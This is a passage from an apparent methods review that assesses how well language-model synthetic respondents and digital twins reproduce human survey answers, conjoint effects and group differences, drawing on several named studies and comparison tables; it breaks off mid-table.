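For individual choices, the researchers used the weighted F1 score. Take all the tasks in which a model chose the first profile. Precision is the share of these in which the person chose it too. Recall is the share of the person's choices of the first profile that the model also made. The F1 score is high only if both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

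The weighted score averages the F1 scores for the two positions, weighting each by how often people chose it. If people chose the two about equally often, the score is close to the share of choices that matched.

No model reached the required 0.7 in any study that allowed the test. That threshold is hard to reach because human answers are noisy. GPT-5.4 matched 68% of people's choices between life stories, which is almost as well as a simulator can do without knowing how individuals differ, and it would probably have failed too. The failure still means that these synthetic respondents can't stand in for particular people.

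### Direction, pattern and size of the effects

Hung and colleagues then estimated AMCEs from the synthetic choices and compared them with the human ones in four ways. The first counts how many have the same sign. The second is their correlation, which is high if the levels with large human effects also have large synthetic effects. The third is the root mean squared error, a typical gap between the two estimates that gives large gaps extra weight:

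RMSE = √(average of (synthetic AMCE − human AMCE)²)

The fourth, coverage, is the share of synthetic estimates that fall inside the 95% intervals of the human estimates. A second human survey of the same size would have coverage of about 83% on average, because its estimates would also contain noise. A good simulator could therefore reach the required 70%.

| Test | Required result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
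| Shares of single levels | Distance below 0.3, correlation above 0.7 | Always passed |
| Whole profiles | No significant difference | Passed in 44 of 165 runs |
| Individual choices | Score above 0.7 | Never passed |
| AMCE direction | Same sign for over 70% of levels | Usually passed or came close |
| AMCE correlation | Above 0.7, allowing for uncertainty | Strong for immigration and climate agreements, weak for several others |
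| AMCE size | Typical error below 5 percentage points | Often failed |
| AMCE coverage | Over 70% inside the human intervals | Rarely passed |

When a model repeated the climate agreements study, it got the direction of the effects right but their size wrong. *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2012), an early version of the study, describes a survey of 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Each person saw four pairs of agreements and chose one from each pair. The agreements differed in their cost to households, how countries shared the costs, how many countries took part, what share of emissions those countries produced, who monitored them and what sanctions they faced.

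Raising the cost from 0.5% to 1% of national income, or $107 a month for an American household, reduced the chance that people chose an agreement by 10 percentage points. Increasing the number of countries from 20 to 80 raised that chance by 9 points, and increasing it to 160 raised it by 15. High sanctions reduced it by 5 points compared with no sanctions. Most of these directions are easy to guess, but a negotiator needs the sizes, for instance to see that 60 more countries almost make up for the higher cost.

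The models did exceptionally well on direction and correlation in this study, but their effect sizes were far from the human ones. A synthetic sample that doubled all four effects above would get every sign right and correlate perfectly with the human results, but its typical error would be just over 10 points, twice the limit.

Some of the error may come from noise in the human answers, which shrank AMCEs to about 70% of their true size in Clayton and colleagues' repeats. With that much shrinkage, a perfect, noise-free simulator would get the trade-offs right but still miss the four recorded effects by more than 4 points on average, which is most of the permitted error.

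An earlier test of the immigration study suggests that the trade-offs can also be wrong. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) showed 10,000 random pairs of applicants to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They told the models to act as immigration officers, like the people in the original study, but gave them no personas. The table shows some of the logit weights.

| Applicant's attribute | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4 / people |
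|---|---|---|---|
| College degree instead of no schooling | 0.92 | 2.41 | 2.6 |
| Doctor instead of janitor | 0.74 | 2.68 | 3.6 |
| Over five years' experience instead of none | 0.59 | 2.48 | 4.2 |
| Job contract instead of plans to look for work | 0.61 | 4.39 | 7.2 |
| No plans to work instead of plans to look for work | −0.86 | −1.40 | 1.6 |
| Interpreter instead of fluent English | −0.84 | −1.96 | 2.3 |
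| From Iraq instead of India | −0.63 | 0.36 | Opposite signs |

The ratio in the last column ranges from 1.6 to 7.2. It would be the same in every row if GPT-4 had the same preferences as people and differed only in being more consistent. People gave a college degree more weight than a job contract, while GPT-4 gave the contract almost twice as much weight as the degree.

People were also much less likely to admit applicants from Iraq, while GPT-4 slightly favoured them. Mao and Zhao see the models' weak reaction to nationality as a sign of safeguards against discrimination. Such safeguards are desirable in real immigration decisions, but they make a model a poor substitute for respondents in a survey that measures prejudice.

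### Effects within subgroups

Hung and colleagues repeated the comparison within groups defined by party, age, education and similar characteristics, and in some cases for particular kinds of profile, because political scientists often want to know whether an attribute matters more to some voters than to others. The synthetic and human estimates still often had the same sign, but the correlations and coverage were lower and varied greatly from group to group. In the housing study, the median correlation across one set of subgroup estimates was negative.

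Human estimates for small groups are noisy, so even a good simulator would do worse here than on the full sample. But the comparison also left out some of the hardest cases, since several of the original studies had divided people by attitudes. In Bechtel and Scheve's data, increasing the number of countries in an agreement from 20 to 160 raised support by 20 points among people who favoured climate cooperation and by 9 points among those who did not. The personas contained only demographic facts such as age, income and politics, which can convey that difference only indirectly.

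### How much the choice of model matters

Researchers who replace people with a language model have to choose a model and a temperature, and other researchers might reasonably choose differently. The stability ratio compares the disagreement between such choices with ordinary sampling error. For each AMCE, Hung and colleagues estimated τ, the spread between settings that remains after allowing for sampling error, and divided it by the typical standard error:

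R = τ / √(average of the squared standard errors)

Suppose five models produce estimates of an effect of 4, 8, 10, 13 and 20 percentage points, each with a standard error of 2. The variance of the estimates is 36. Sampling error explains 4 of that, leaving 32, so τ is about 5.7 and the ratio is 2.8. If runs at three temperatures gave estimates of 10, 11 and 12 points instead, sampling error could explain all of the variation and the ratio would be 0.

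When the researchers compared models, many effects in every study had a ratio above 1, and some were far above it. Changing only the temperature mattered much less, with a median ratio close to 0 in Teele and colleagues' candidate study. No model was consistently the best, so a researcher could not avoid the problem by always using the same one.

A bigger survey has smaller standard errors, so the same disagreement in percentage points produces a higher ratio, and the spread between settings was often small in absolute terms. The five models also included Llama 3.2 3B, which always picked the first room in the hotel study. Leaving out such a weak model might make the remaining ones look more consistent.

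### The range of conclusions from defensible settings

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, tested many more combinations of settings, but on ordinary survey questions rather than choice experiments. The first of two studies used 85 people's answers to two psychological scales. One measures the belief that people get what they deserve, and the other compares gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. Cummins simulated these people in 252 ways, varying the model, the temperature or amount of reasoning, the demographic details, and whether the model answered the questions together or separately.

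The two scales correlated at 0.26 among people. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 depending on the settings, so a researcher could have reported a strong positive link, a clear negative one or none. The most accurate version used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 and gave 0.24. Raising the temperature to 1.5 gave −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 gave 0.00.

With only 85 people, chance can cause large errors. When Cummins split the human sample in two and used one half to estimate the other half's correlation, the estimate was typically off by 0.24. The simulations' estimates were typically off by 0.26. But chance does not explain the full range of simulated correlations, from −0.40 to 0.78. The standard error of a correlation of 0.26 in a sample this size is only about 0.1, and the same range appeared among the versions with a temperature of 0, where the models' answers contain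 little randomness.

The small sample also helps explain why temperature seems to matter more here than in the choice experiments. An AMCE averages over thousands of choices, so random variation in single answers affects it less. Hung and colleagues dropped a planned test at a temperature of 1.5 after GPT-4o produced rambling answers hundreds of lines long.

The second study repeated part of the 2023 paper by Argyle and colleagues that introduced silicon sampling. In the original, GPT-3 predicted each of a person's survey answers from the others, and the researchers checked whether the predictions were related to those other answers as strongly as the real answers were. The strengths of these relationships in the human and simulated data correlated at 0.72. Cummins tried 66 other versions on 500 of the respondents. Among the 53 that gave enough usable answers, the correlation ranged from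 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The published result was better than most of these versions, but not unusually good.

Settings that worked well for one purpose often failed for another. GPT-3.5 with full personal details and a temperature of 1.5 did best in the second study but was worse than about three-quarters of the versions in the first. In the first study, versions that ranked people more accurately on the just-world scale tended to be less accurate about the link between the two scales.

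Cummins recommends choosing the settings on one half of a human sample and checking them on the other. In the first study, the best version was off by 0.003 on the first half and by 0.38 on the second. In the second study, which had far more people, the best version scored 0.88 on the first half and 0.80 on the second. The method therefore needs a fairly large human sample, which reduces the savings from simulation.

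In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh take the same approach to questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies, using a grid of 2,592 combinations across six models. They point out that researchers usually do not disclose the choices behind their prompts, so a reader who sees only one result cannot tell whether it is typical.

### Older models and famous studies

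Hung and colleagues planned to add Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model, to their mostly 2024 models, but dropped it because its reasoning was slow and expensive. They describe their results as evidence about affordable research practice, not about the limits of the technology.

More capable models may well do better, as GPT-5.4's results on life stories suggest. But in that study, reasoning made GPT-5.4's trade-offs less accurate, and Cummins found no general advantage for newer models, although the newest he tested were the small versions of GPT-5. It is reasonable to expect progress on effect sizes, but nobody has yet shown it on these six experiments.

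The models may recall these widely cited studies, which could bias the findings in the other direction. Hung and colleagues argue that this strengthens their negative findings, because recall should bring synthetic answers closer to human ones. The argument is sound for these models, which would probably do no better on an unknown study, but it does not rule out better results from a stronger model.

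GPT-4 also cannot have recalled all the published findings, because it did not reproduce the penalty for Iraqi applicants reported in the immigration study. To separate recall from simulation, Hung and colleagues suggest running the synthetic survey alongside a new human one, before the results are published.

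## Predicting one person's answers

The synthetic respondents in Hung and colleagues' political experiments predicted individual choices poorly, but their prompts contained only demographic facts. Other researchers have given models much more information, including a person's earlier choices, answers to hundreds of questions, a two-hour interview or years of online posts. A model that uses this information well should predict better than a rule that ignores it, such as predicting the most common answer for everyone. It also matters whether a conventional statistical model could predict as well from the same information.

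### Earlier choices about home heating

A British household whose gas boiler has broken down might choose between a new gas boiler, a boiler that can also burn hydrogen, and a heat pump. *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models* (Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar, 2025) tested whether language models could predict such choices, using a survey of 561 people in the UK. The survey had three sets of questions, which covered heating technology, energy-saving building work, and whether to own the heating system or pay for it as a service. Each set had six questions with three options, which differed in attributes such as upfront and running costs. The models had to predict each person's sixth answer. The survey data were unpublished, so the answers could not have been in the models' training data.

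The table shows the share of correct predictions. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Always predicting the most common answer in each set would be right 43% of the time on average, according to the counts in the paper.

| Information about the person | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and size of the home only | 42% | 41% | 37% | 47% |
| Demographics | 41% | 40% | 39% | 47% |
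| Values and attitudes | 31% | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| Five earlier choices | 48% | 50% | 50% | 77% |
| Earlier choices and demographics | 42% | 45% | 51% | 75% |
| All of these | 38% | 44% | 47% | 72% |

Only the earlier choices helped much, and only DeepSeek-R1, the one model that reasons at length before answering, used them well. Demographics added almost nothing. Information about values and attitudes made every model less accurate. When Mistral was given only these, it chose major building work in 480 of its 543 valid answers, while 44 of the 561 people did. GPT-3.5 chose the gas boiler at most four times under any prompt, while 173 people chose it.

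Wang and colleagues suggest that long prompts make the models lose focus, which may explain why accuracy fell when they added facts to the earlier choices. But attitudes on their own also lowered accuracy, probably because the models took general statements about protecting nature too literally, while people who agreed with those statements still cared about cost and disruption. DeepSeek-R1 was also less accurate for some groups. With all the information in the prompt, it correctly predicted 63% of choices in households earning under £25,000 and 72% in richer ones.

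A mixed logit model predicted 60% of the choices, better than the three weaker language models but well below DeepSeek-R1. This comparison may not be fair, because the mixed logit result comes from unpublished work and the paper doesn't describe its inputs. A mixed logit model can predict from the preferences of the whole population, or it can first use a person's earlier choices to estimate that person's weights. Only the second version would use the same information as DeepSeek-R1.

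An even simpler rule is to predict that people will choose the type of option they chose most often before. Someone who has picked the gas boiler five times will probably pick it again, and predicting that requires no understanding of trade-offs. The study compares the models with random guessing and mixed logit but not with this rule. Its results therefore show that earlier choices help predict later ones, but not that a language model is needed to use them.

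### Treatment choices by generated patients

In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict 50 synthetic patients' choices between two cancer treatments. The treatments differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, health limitations and out-of-pocket cost. The researchers generated the patients' answers from a choice experiment with people who had a history of cancer, which allowed 48 questions per patient.

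Researchers usually generate such patients by estimating weights from the real answers, giving each synthetic patient a set of weights and applying the logit formula. If these patients were generated this way, their answers followed a fixed rule apart from random noise. Real patients may get tired, overlook an attribute or change their minds during the survey. A test on synthetic patients therefore shows whether GPT-4 can work out a rule from examples, which is easier than predicting a real person's answers. It would also favour a conventional choice model, because that model would have exactly the right form. The highest possible accuracy would depend on how much noise the researchers added, rather than on how consistent real patients are.

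Cheng and colleagues ran four experiments, in which random guessing would be right half the time:

- GPT-4 saw a patient's answers to the same 28 questions each time and predicted the other 20. It was right 70.5% of the time.
- With 28 randomly selected questions, accuracy was almost the same, at 69.9%, but varied more.
- With fewer examples, accuracy was 53% after five questions and 64% after ten, and then levelled off.
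- GPT-4 was more accurate when the two treatments differed more clearly.

The first two experiments reached about 70% accuracy with 28 examples, so accuracy probably kept improving somewhat after ten. Cheng and colleagues describe it as comparable to the accuracy of surrogates, who make decisions on a patient's behalf. The comparison is loose, because surrogates have to predict what a real person would want.

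Five earlier choices barely improved GPT-4's predictions here, although they greatly improved DeepSeek-R1's in the heating survey. DeepSeek-R1 is a stronger model, but the kind of options offered may also have mattered. A preference for heat pumps shows in the name of the chosen option. Treatments that differ only in attribute levels have no such label, so a model has to infer from a few choices how much survival the patient would give up to save money.

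### Twins built from surveys and interviews

A digital twin contains far more information about one person than these prompts did. The best-known public collection is *Twin-2K-500*, for which Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans in early 2025. Participants spent an average of 2.4 hours on four surveys and answered 500 different questions. Of these, 279 measured personality and 85 cognitive abilities such as numeracy. The rest covered demographics, attitudes to risk and fairness, classic experiments on biased thinking, and the 40 purchase decisions from Gui and Toubia's pricing study.

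The researchers held back the experiments and purchase decisions and built the twins from everything else. The fourth survey repeated the 88 held-back questions to measure how consistently people answered them. For yes-or-no questions, accuracy is the share of answers that match. For scales, it is

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the two answers) / (range of the scale)

If a twin answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the person answers 5, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six, so it scores 83%. People scored 81.7% when their answers were compared with their own earlier ones. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a later study by many of the same researchers, reports that the twins scored about 72%, or 88% of the people's own score. But the twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects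 tested.

Park and colleagues built twins from interviews instead. An AI system interviewed each participant by voice about their life and their views on society, making up follow-up questions in response. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to predict answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, excluding those that overlap closely with the interview. On this survey, accuracy means matching the person's answer exactly.

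| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Claude with demographics | 60.4% |
| Claude with a short self-description | 59.7% |
| Claude with survey answers | 69.3% |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Boosted trees with demographics and survey answers | 72.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuned on interviews and survey answers | 75.2% |
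| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Claude's 72.8% is 92% of the test-retest ceiling, but the 20-point gap between guessing the most common answer and people's own repeated answers is a more informative yardstick. The best twins closed about two-thirds of that gap, while demographics closed almost none of it. Claude Opus 5.5 is a recent and capable model, so demographics probably did poorly because age, race and party reveal little about one person, rather than because the model failed to use them.

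Park and colleagues also confirmed that the twins capture something individual by comparing each one with a generic simulation that had no information about the person. With only demographics in the prompt, Claude agreed with the generic simulation 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time. With the interview and survey answers in the prompt, it agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time.

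The interview contained an explicit answer to about one question in ten and gave Claude a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student is unlikely to have a supervisor at work.

The twins were no better than simpler methods at predicting decisions about real money. Participants played five economic games about sharing money and trusting others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins given interview and survey answers missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Claude given demographics missed by 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everyone would miss by 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later differed by only 0.21, so better predictions should have been possible. This matters for choice experiments because a detailed account of someone's opinions may not reveal how they trade money against other goals.

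### How accuracy can be high and correlation low

The mega-study by Peng and colleagues tested the Twin-2K-500 twins on 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article and likelihood of applying for a job. Several studies were new or unpublished, which reduces the risk that the model recalled their results. GPT-4.1 received each person's answers to all 500 questions, about 128,000 characters of text, then answered the same surveys as the person.

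The twins' accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 74.6% when the prompt contained only demographics and 73.4% when it contained no information about the person. Random answers scored 62.9%, because near misses earn partial credit. On a continuous scale, a random answer scores 50% on average when the person's answer is at one end and 75% when it is in the middle. So GPT-4.1 achieved 10.5 of its 11.9 percentage points of improvement over random answers without any information about the person.

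Peng and colleagues also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers for each outcome, and it averaged only 0.197. Correlation measures whether people who give higher answers than others have twins who do the same. It ignores how far apart a person's answer and their twin's answer are. An invented example on a scale from 1 to 7 shows how different the two measures can be.

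| Person | Real answer | Same prediction for all | Right order, two points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Carla | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| David | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Emma | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| *Accuracy* | | 93% | 67% |
| *Correlation* | | none | 1.00 |

Predicting 5 for everyone is highly accurate because people's answers are close together, but it doesn't show how Emma differs from Ana. The other predictions capture those differences perfectly but get every answer wrong. The mega-study found a similar contrast for one outcome, a measure of lack of control. Going from demographics to the full set of answers raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy rose only from 89.2% to 90.7%.

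A company needs correlation to rank customers by how likely they are to respond to an offer, and accuracy to predict what a customer will answer. A correlation of 0.197 helps only a little, even for ranking people. If answers followed a bell curve, ranking two randomly chosen people by their twins' answers would give the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Correlations from different studies are not always comparable. Peng and colleagues correlated predicted and actual answers across people for each question, while an earlier version of Park and colleagues' study correlated them across questions for each person. The second method tends to give higher figures, because a model can score well just by predicting which statements most people agree with.

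### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues identify five ways in which the twins distort people's answers, and compare the twins to funhouse mirrors.

Insufficient individuation means that the twins are too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. Stereotyping means that a twin gives the answer typical of the person's demographic group even where the person disagrees with it. Park and colleagues found the same problem in their simulations based on short self-descriptions. When a person's answer differed from the one predicted by their demographics, the simulation gave the predicted answer more often than the person's own.

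The twins showed representation bias, in that they were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, and moderate political views and religious attendance. They also showed ideological biases. Their answers expressed more willingness to pay taxes for universal healthcare, and more acceptance of algorithms in hiring, than their human counterparts' answers did. In one study, people gave lower ratings to ideas they were told came from digital twins, while the twins gave lower ratings to ideas labelled as human.

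The last distortion is hyper-rationality. The twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly, including questions about fees and surcharges that many of the people they modeled got wrong. A twin of a badly informed customer may therefore react to a hidden fee that the customer would not notice.

Detailed personal information reduces some of these problems. In Park and colleagues' study, adding the interview and survey answers cut the accuracy gap between education groups from 6.9 to 2.7 percentage points. The twins' answers matched the person's own slightly more often than the demographic stereotype, and showed almost no political lean. But their answers still varied too little, and their choices in the economic games were just as hyper-rational as before. Park and colleagues used a newer model and different questions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the interviews.

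### Comparison with statistical models

A low correlation can mean that the model uses its information badly or that the information is a weak predictor of the answer. To distinguish these possibilities, Peng and colleagues trained a conventional model, XGBoost, on the same 500 answers. XGBoost builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the previous ones. Unlike the twins, it can only predict answers to questions that other people have already answered.

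XGBoost needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation and about 75 to match their accuracy. Even with 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29. This suggests that the 500 answers contain too little information about these outcomes for any method to predict them well.

Park and colleagues' boosted trees, a method of the same kind, learned from more people. To predict the answers to a question, they used the answers that about 840 people, four-fifths of the participants, gave to it. The trees scored 72.6%, practically the same as Claude's best result, which used both survey answers and interviews. With survey answers alone, Claude scored 69.3%. The fine-tuned Qwen model, which learned from both the interviews and other people's answers, did better than both the trees and Claude. When fine-tuned on demographics alone, the same model scored only 62.2%.

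*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, by Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), makes a similar comparison using a Taiwanese election survey of 1,206 people. The language models received each person's demographics and answers to 28 questions, and predicted their answers to 14 others. The conventional model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It received the same information about each person and was also trained on data from about 960 other respondents.

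| Predictor | Exact matches | Spread of predictions (people = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 46.6% | |
| Logistic regression with demographics | 47.0% | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 0.84 |
| Random forest | 58.3% | 0.72 |

The best language model's accuracy was about halfway between that of always guessing the most common answer and that of the random forest. The model had no examples of other individuals' answers to the target questions, but its prompt included the overall share of people who chose each answer. All three language models could therefore have scored 46.6% by always picking the most common answer given in the prompt, and Gemma 3 scored barely higher.

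The results varied greatly by topic. On which party would do most to improve welfare, the language models averaged 67%, slightly better than the random forest. On Taiwan's independence from or unification with China, which people rated from 0 to 10, the models averaged 23% and the forest 56%. Ku and colleagues think the scale is hard to predict from other answers, and safety training may also make models evasive on this topic. Removing the safety training made gpt-oss worse on this question and Gemma 3 better, so safety training can't explain the gap in general.

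The last column shows that the random forest's predictions also varied too little, even less than those of the two better language models. Good predictions from incomplete information often vary less than the real answers, because when the known facts leave several answers possible, the safest guess is close to the average. Language models are therefore not the only reason digital twins vary too little.

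These comparisons favour language models when nobody has answered the new question yet. Once a few hundred people have answered it, a conventional model given the same facts does about as well or better. Many choice experiments have that many respondents, so a company that has finished one gains little by using digital twins to predict its other customers' answers.

### How much information a twin needs

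Long surveys and interviews are expensive. Park and colleagues paid participants $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. But much less information may be enough to predict a person's answers. When they randomly removed 80% of the interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. In the mega-study, a summary about a tenth as long as the full set of answers worked about as well.

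Companies also hold years of records that they did not collect for this purpose. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run for 41 years. They tested 60 combinations of model, prompt format, reasoning and amount of information on 183 questions that the twins had not seen. They added questions in order of entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly. A question that nearly everyone answers the same way reveals little about any one person. The most informative three-quarters of the questions gave most of the benefit at a much lower cost.

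The best accuracy was 78.8%, a little above the mega-study's figure, but the best correlation was 0.590, about three times the mega-study's. The difference may come mainly from the questions. The panel covers subjects such as work, family and household equipment, where one fact often follows from another, while the mega-study measured reactions to new experiments. A twin given someone's job and family situation may predict their working hours well but not their reaction to a new product. In Kinzinger and Hartmann's tests, the original questions and answers worked better than a written summary when the prompt included all the information. Letting the model reason before answering raised the correlation but not the accuracy.

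### Twins of reviewers in a choice experiment

Product reviews are another existing source. Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Your Reviews Replicate You*, built twins of 200 active users of a Reddit forum about computer monitors. For each user, they collected up to 1,000 posts and comments from across the site. When a twin makes a choice, a search system finds the user's most relevant posts and adds them to the prompt.

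To test the twins, the researchers found 163 comments in which a user compared two levels of an attribute, such as two types of screen, and said which was better. They gave the twin only posts from before that comment and had it predict the preference. It was right 87.7% of the time. That rate corresponds to 143 correct answers, but the paper reports 149, which would be 91%. In one case, the twin used earlier posts to correctly predict that a user would prefer a lower resolution to 4K.

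Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, but if most forum users prefer the same type of screen, a model could score well just by knowing the popular choice. Xuan and colleagues report that twins without access to the posts gave similar answers regardless of the user, but not how often those answers were right, which would be a more useful baseline than 50%. People who write a comparison probably also have stronger opinions than most buyers, which makes them easier to predict.

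The 200 twins, running on GPT-5.1, then took part in a choice experiment with 16 pairs of monitors. Screen type had the largest effect on their choices, followed by resolution, size and refresh rate, while screen shape hardly mattered. The monitors had no prices, so the results can't be used to estimate willingness to pay. The 163 comments concern one attribute at a time, but choosing between whole monitors requires trading attributes against each other. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that they never compared the twins' choices with those of the real users. They could do so by asking some of the 200 users to choose a monitor from each of the same 16 pairs.

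## Differences between and within groups in opinion surveys

Pollsters and market researchers usually want to know how a group answers, such as what share of Republicans or young parents supports a policy, rather than what one person thinks. A simulator that predicts individuals poorly could still predict groups well. Opinion surveys are a good way to test this because many have thousands of respondents and record each person's age, party, race and income.

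In September 2026, Pew Research Center, a non-profit known for its surveys of American opinion, published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) compared the answers of digital twins, each based on a profile of a person, with high-quality poll results. They looked separately at questions about current events and factual knowledge, and at how the results changed with the AI model. They concluded that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly and are especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Their chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* adds that synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

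Pew has a stake in the result, since its reputation depends on interviewing people. Deane (2026) states in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that the center does not use AI to create or model public opinion. But academic researchers, who do not share this stake, have found similar errors.

### Two errors behind a correct total

Suppose two groups are the same size, and 70% of the first and 40% of the second support a policy. The table compares these percentages with those in two invented synthetic samples, one that exaggerates the difference between the groups and one that understates it.

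| | Real | Exaggerated | Understated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support in the first group | 70% | 95% | 60% |
| Support in the second group | 40% | 15% | 50% |
| *Overall support* | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Variance between groups | 0.0225 | 0.16 | 0.0025 |
| Average variance within groups | 0.225 | 0.0875 | 0.245 |
| *Total variance* | 0.2475 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 |

Overall support is 55% in all three samples, so comparing the totals would reveal no error. The variance between groups is the average squared distance between each group's support and overall support. The real groups are each 15 points away, which gives 0.15² = 0.0225. In the exaggerated sample, they are each 40 points away, which gives 0.40² = 0.16, about seven times the real variance.

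The variance within a group measures how much its members disagree. For a yes-or-no question it is p(1 − p), where p is the group's support, so it is highest at an even split and zero when everyone agrees. The two kinds of variance add up:

total variance = variance between groups + average variance within groups

The total variance in answers to a yes-or-no question depends only on overall support, so a simulator that gets overall support right but exaggerates the differences between groups must understate the disagreement within them. On a rating scale, a simulator can get the average answer right and still have too little total variance, so it can understate both the differences between groups and the disagreement within them.

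Both of Pew's findings could have the same cause. If every synthetic respondent gave its group's most common answer, support in the example would be 100% and 0%. If real support were instead 70% and 60%, simulated support would be 100% in both groups, and the answer would look universal. Such a simulator exaggerates differences between groups on opposite sides of 50% and erases differences between groups on the same side.

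*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, for groups defined by sex, age, education, race, income and employment. The models exaggerated group differences on some topics and understated them on others. For example, the surveys found group differences in reported access to services, but the models' answers showed none. The models also rarely identified which groups differed most.

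The models' answers for each group were less accurate than the survey's average answer would have been if used for every group. This can happen even when a model gets the direction of every difference right. In the example, assigning 55% to both groups is wrong by 15 points for each, while the exaggerated sample is wrong by 25. The models were also less accurate for racial and ethnic minorities and for people who had less education, had lower incomes or were out of work. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question, so a correction that works for one model may not work for another.

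### Personas that determine the answer

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) measured variance both between and within groups using the European Social Survey. They selected 14,000 respondents, 500 from each of 28 countries, and built a synthetic respondent from each person's attributes, including country and personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered as these synthetic respondents, using 15 attitude questions that the real people had also answered.

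The researchers used the facts in the persona to predict the answers, separately for people and for each model. The variance these facts explain is similar to the variance between groups, if everyone with the same profile counts as one group. The table gives the explained variance as a fraction of the total human variance. The other figures for the models are approximations calculated from the paper's results.

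| Variance in the answers | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the persona | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Not explained by the persona | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| *Total* | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

People who share a profile still disagree a lot. The profile explains less than a fifth of the variance in people's answers, compared with about 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. The models' answers vary two to three times as much as people's between profiles, but only a fifth to a third as much within them. Gemini's answers vary almost as much as people's overall, so comparing total variance alone would miss most of this difference.

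Noise in the human answers cannot explain the whole gap. Even if half of the human variance were noise, the profile would explain only about 38% of the rest. Asking a model again with the same persona produced only 12% as much variation as there is between people with the same profile, so repeated sampling doesn't restore the missing variation.

The models were fairly good at giving the typical answer for a profile. Their answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated average human answer for that profile, compared with 0.44 for people's own answers. But the models' answers correlated with those of the matched person at only 0.28 and 0.26. Always giving the exact profile average would have produced a correlation of 0.44, so the models fell well short of what is possible using the profile alone.

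The models relied too heavily on a few facts. Personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in Gemini's answers and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's, compared with a third for people, whose country mattered more. The fact closest in meaning to the question usually had the most influence. When the researchers left out the three most influential facts, about half of the variation explained by the persona disappeared. When they left out only the most influential one, the second took its place for 13 of the 15 questions. Gui and Toubia suspected something similar when longer personas made their purchase predictions worse.

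### Missing spread and unrealistic combinations

*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) used a stronger model, GPT-5.4, to simulate 2,012 Singaporeans from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Each person had 30 synthetic counterparts, which answered eight questions about immigration and 19 about whether certain acts are ever justifiable. The average answers were moderately accurate, but the spread of opinion was again too small.

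Lam and colleagues also drew a map of the answers, in which two answers are close together if the same people tend to give both. The map of GPT-5.4's answers looked little like the human one. Having the model answer all at once, rather than in a series of small prompts, was at least as accurate and cost about $300 instead of $600, but it had the same weaknesses.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested whether synthetic respondents have realistic combinations of opinions. They used 100 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey and 100 from the 2024 American National Election Studies. The distance between two respondents is the average difference between their answers. For each real person, the researchers measured the distance to the nearest synthetic respondent and the distance to the nearest other real person:

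coverage gap = (distance to nearest synthetic respondent) / (distance to nearest other person)

The measure uses the 95th percentile of both distances, so it depends on the people whose views are hardest to match. A new sample of real people should score about 1, and a higher score means that the synthetic sample leaves some real people without a close counterpart. The researchers calculated the score within groups of people who shared up to eight attributes.

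The study compared six language models with two simple statistical methods. One draws each answer independently from the group's real distribution, so it ignores any connection between questions. The other, a copula, also reproduces the correlations between pairs of questions.

| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey | Election survey |
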